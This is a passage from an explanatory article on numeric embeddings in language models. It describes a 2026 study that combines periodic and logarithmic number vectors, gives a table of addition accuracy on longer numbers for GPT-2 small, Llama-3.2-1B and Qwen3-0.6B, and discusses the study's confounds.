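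Researchers also tried to give a model two kinds of circles at once, one based on the number and one on its logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, so the logarithmic circles make multiplication easy and addition hard. To benefit from both, the model would have had to learn which kind to use for each task, and these attempts failed.

The most explicit combination dates from 2026. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, the vector for a number x is a sum of three parts:

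num(x) = W·φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x|+1)) + s(x)

The first part contains circles whose periods are powers of ten from 0.001 to 10¹², the second is a small network that receives the logarithm of the number's size, and the third marks the sign. In the larger models this vector is added to the usual token embeddings. In GPT-2 small it replaces them, and a separate decoder produces the answer digit by digit. The researchers trained each model on addition up to a certain number of digits and then tested it on longer numbers:

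| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | ordinary text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | combined vector, separate decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | combined vector added | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
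| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | combined vector added | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | digit positions marked | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The combined vector helps every model, but accuracy still collapses when the numbers get a few digits longer. The method in the last row only marks which column each digit belongs to, without supplying size or residues, yet it does better than the combined vector on the longest numbers. For long numbers, lining up the digits seems to be a bigger obstacle than representing them.

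In Llama-3.2-1B, the new training also raised a linear probe's accuracy at reading the last digit of the sum from 12.7% to 84.8%. Performance still collapsed on longer numbers, so a readable last digit does not by itself give a model a general method for adding.

The study does not compare the circles with the logarithm, so it cannot show whether the model needed both. The decoder for GPT-2 small also receives the digits of both numbers in aligned columns, and the larger models were trained on extra tasks such as predicting carries. Either of these could explain part of the gains.

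A cleaner experiment would train the same model with only a size component, with only circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and with both, using the same output method and training data each time. If the error-tolerance argument is right, the size-only model should make mostly small errors in exact addition, the circles-only model should make errors that are multiples of 10, and the model with both should match the size-only model's accuracy with a much less precise size component.
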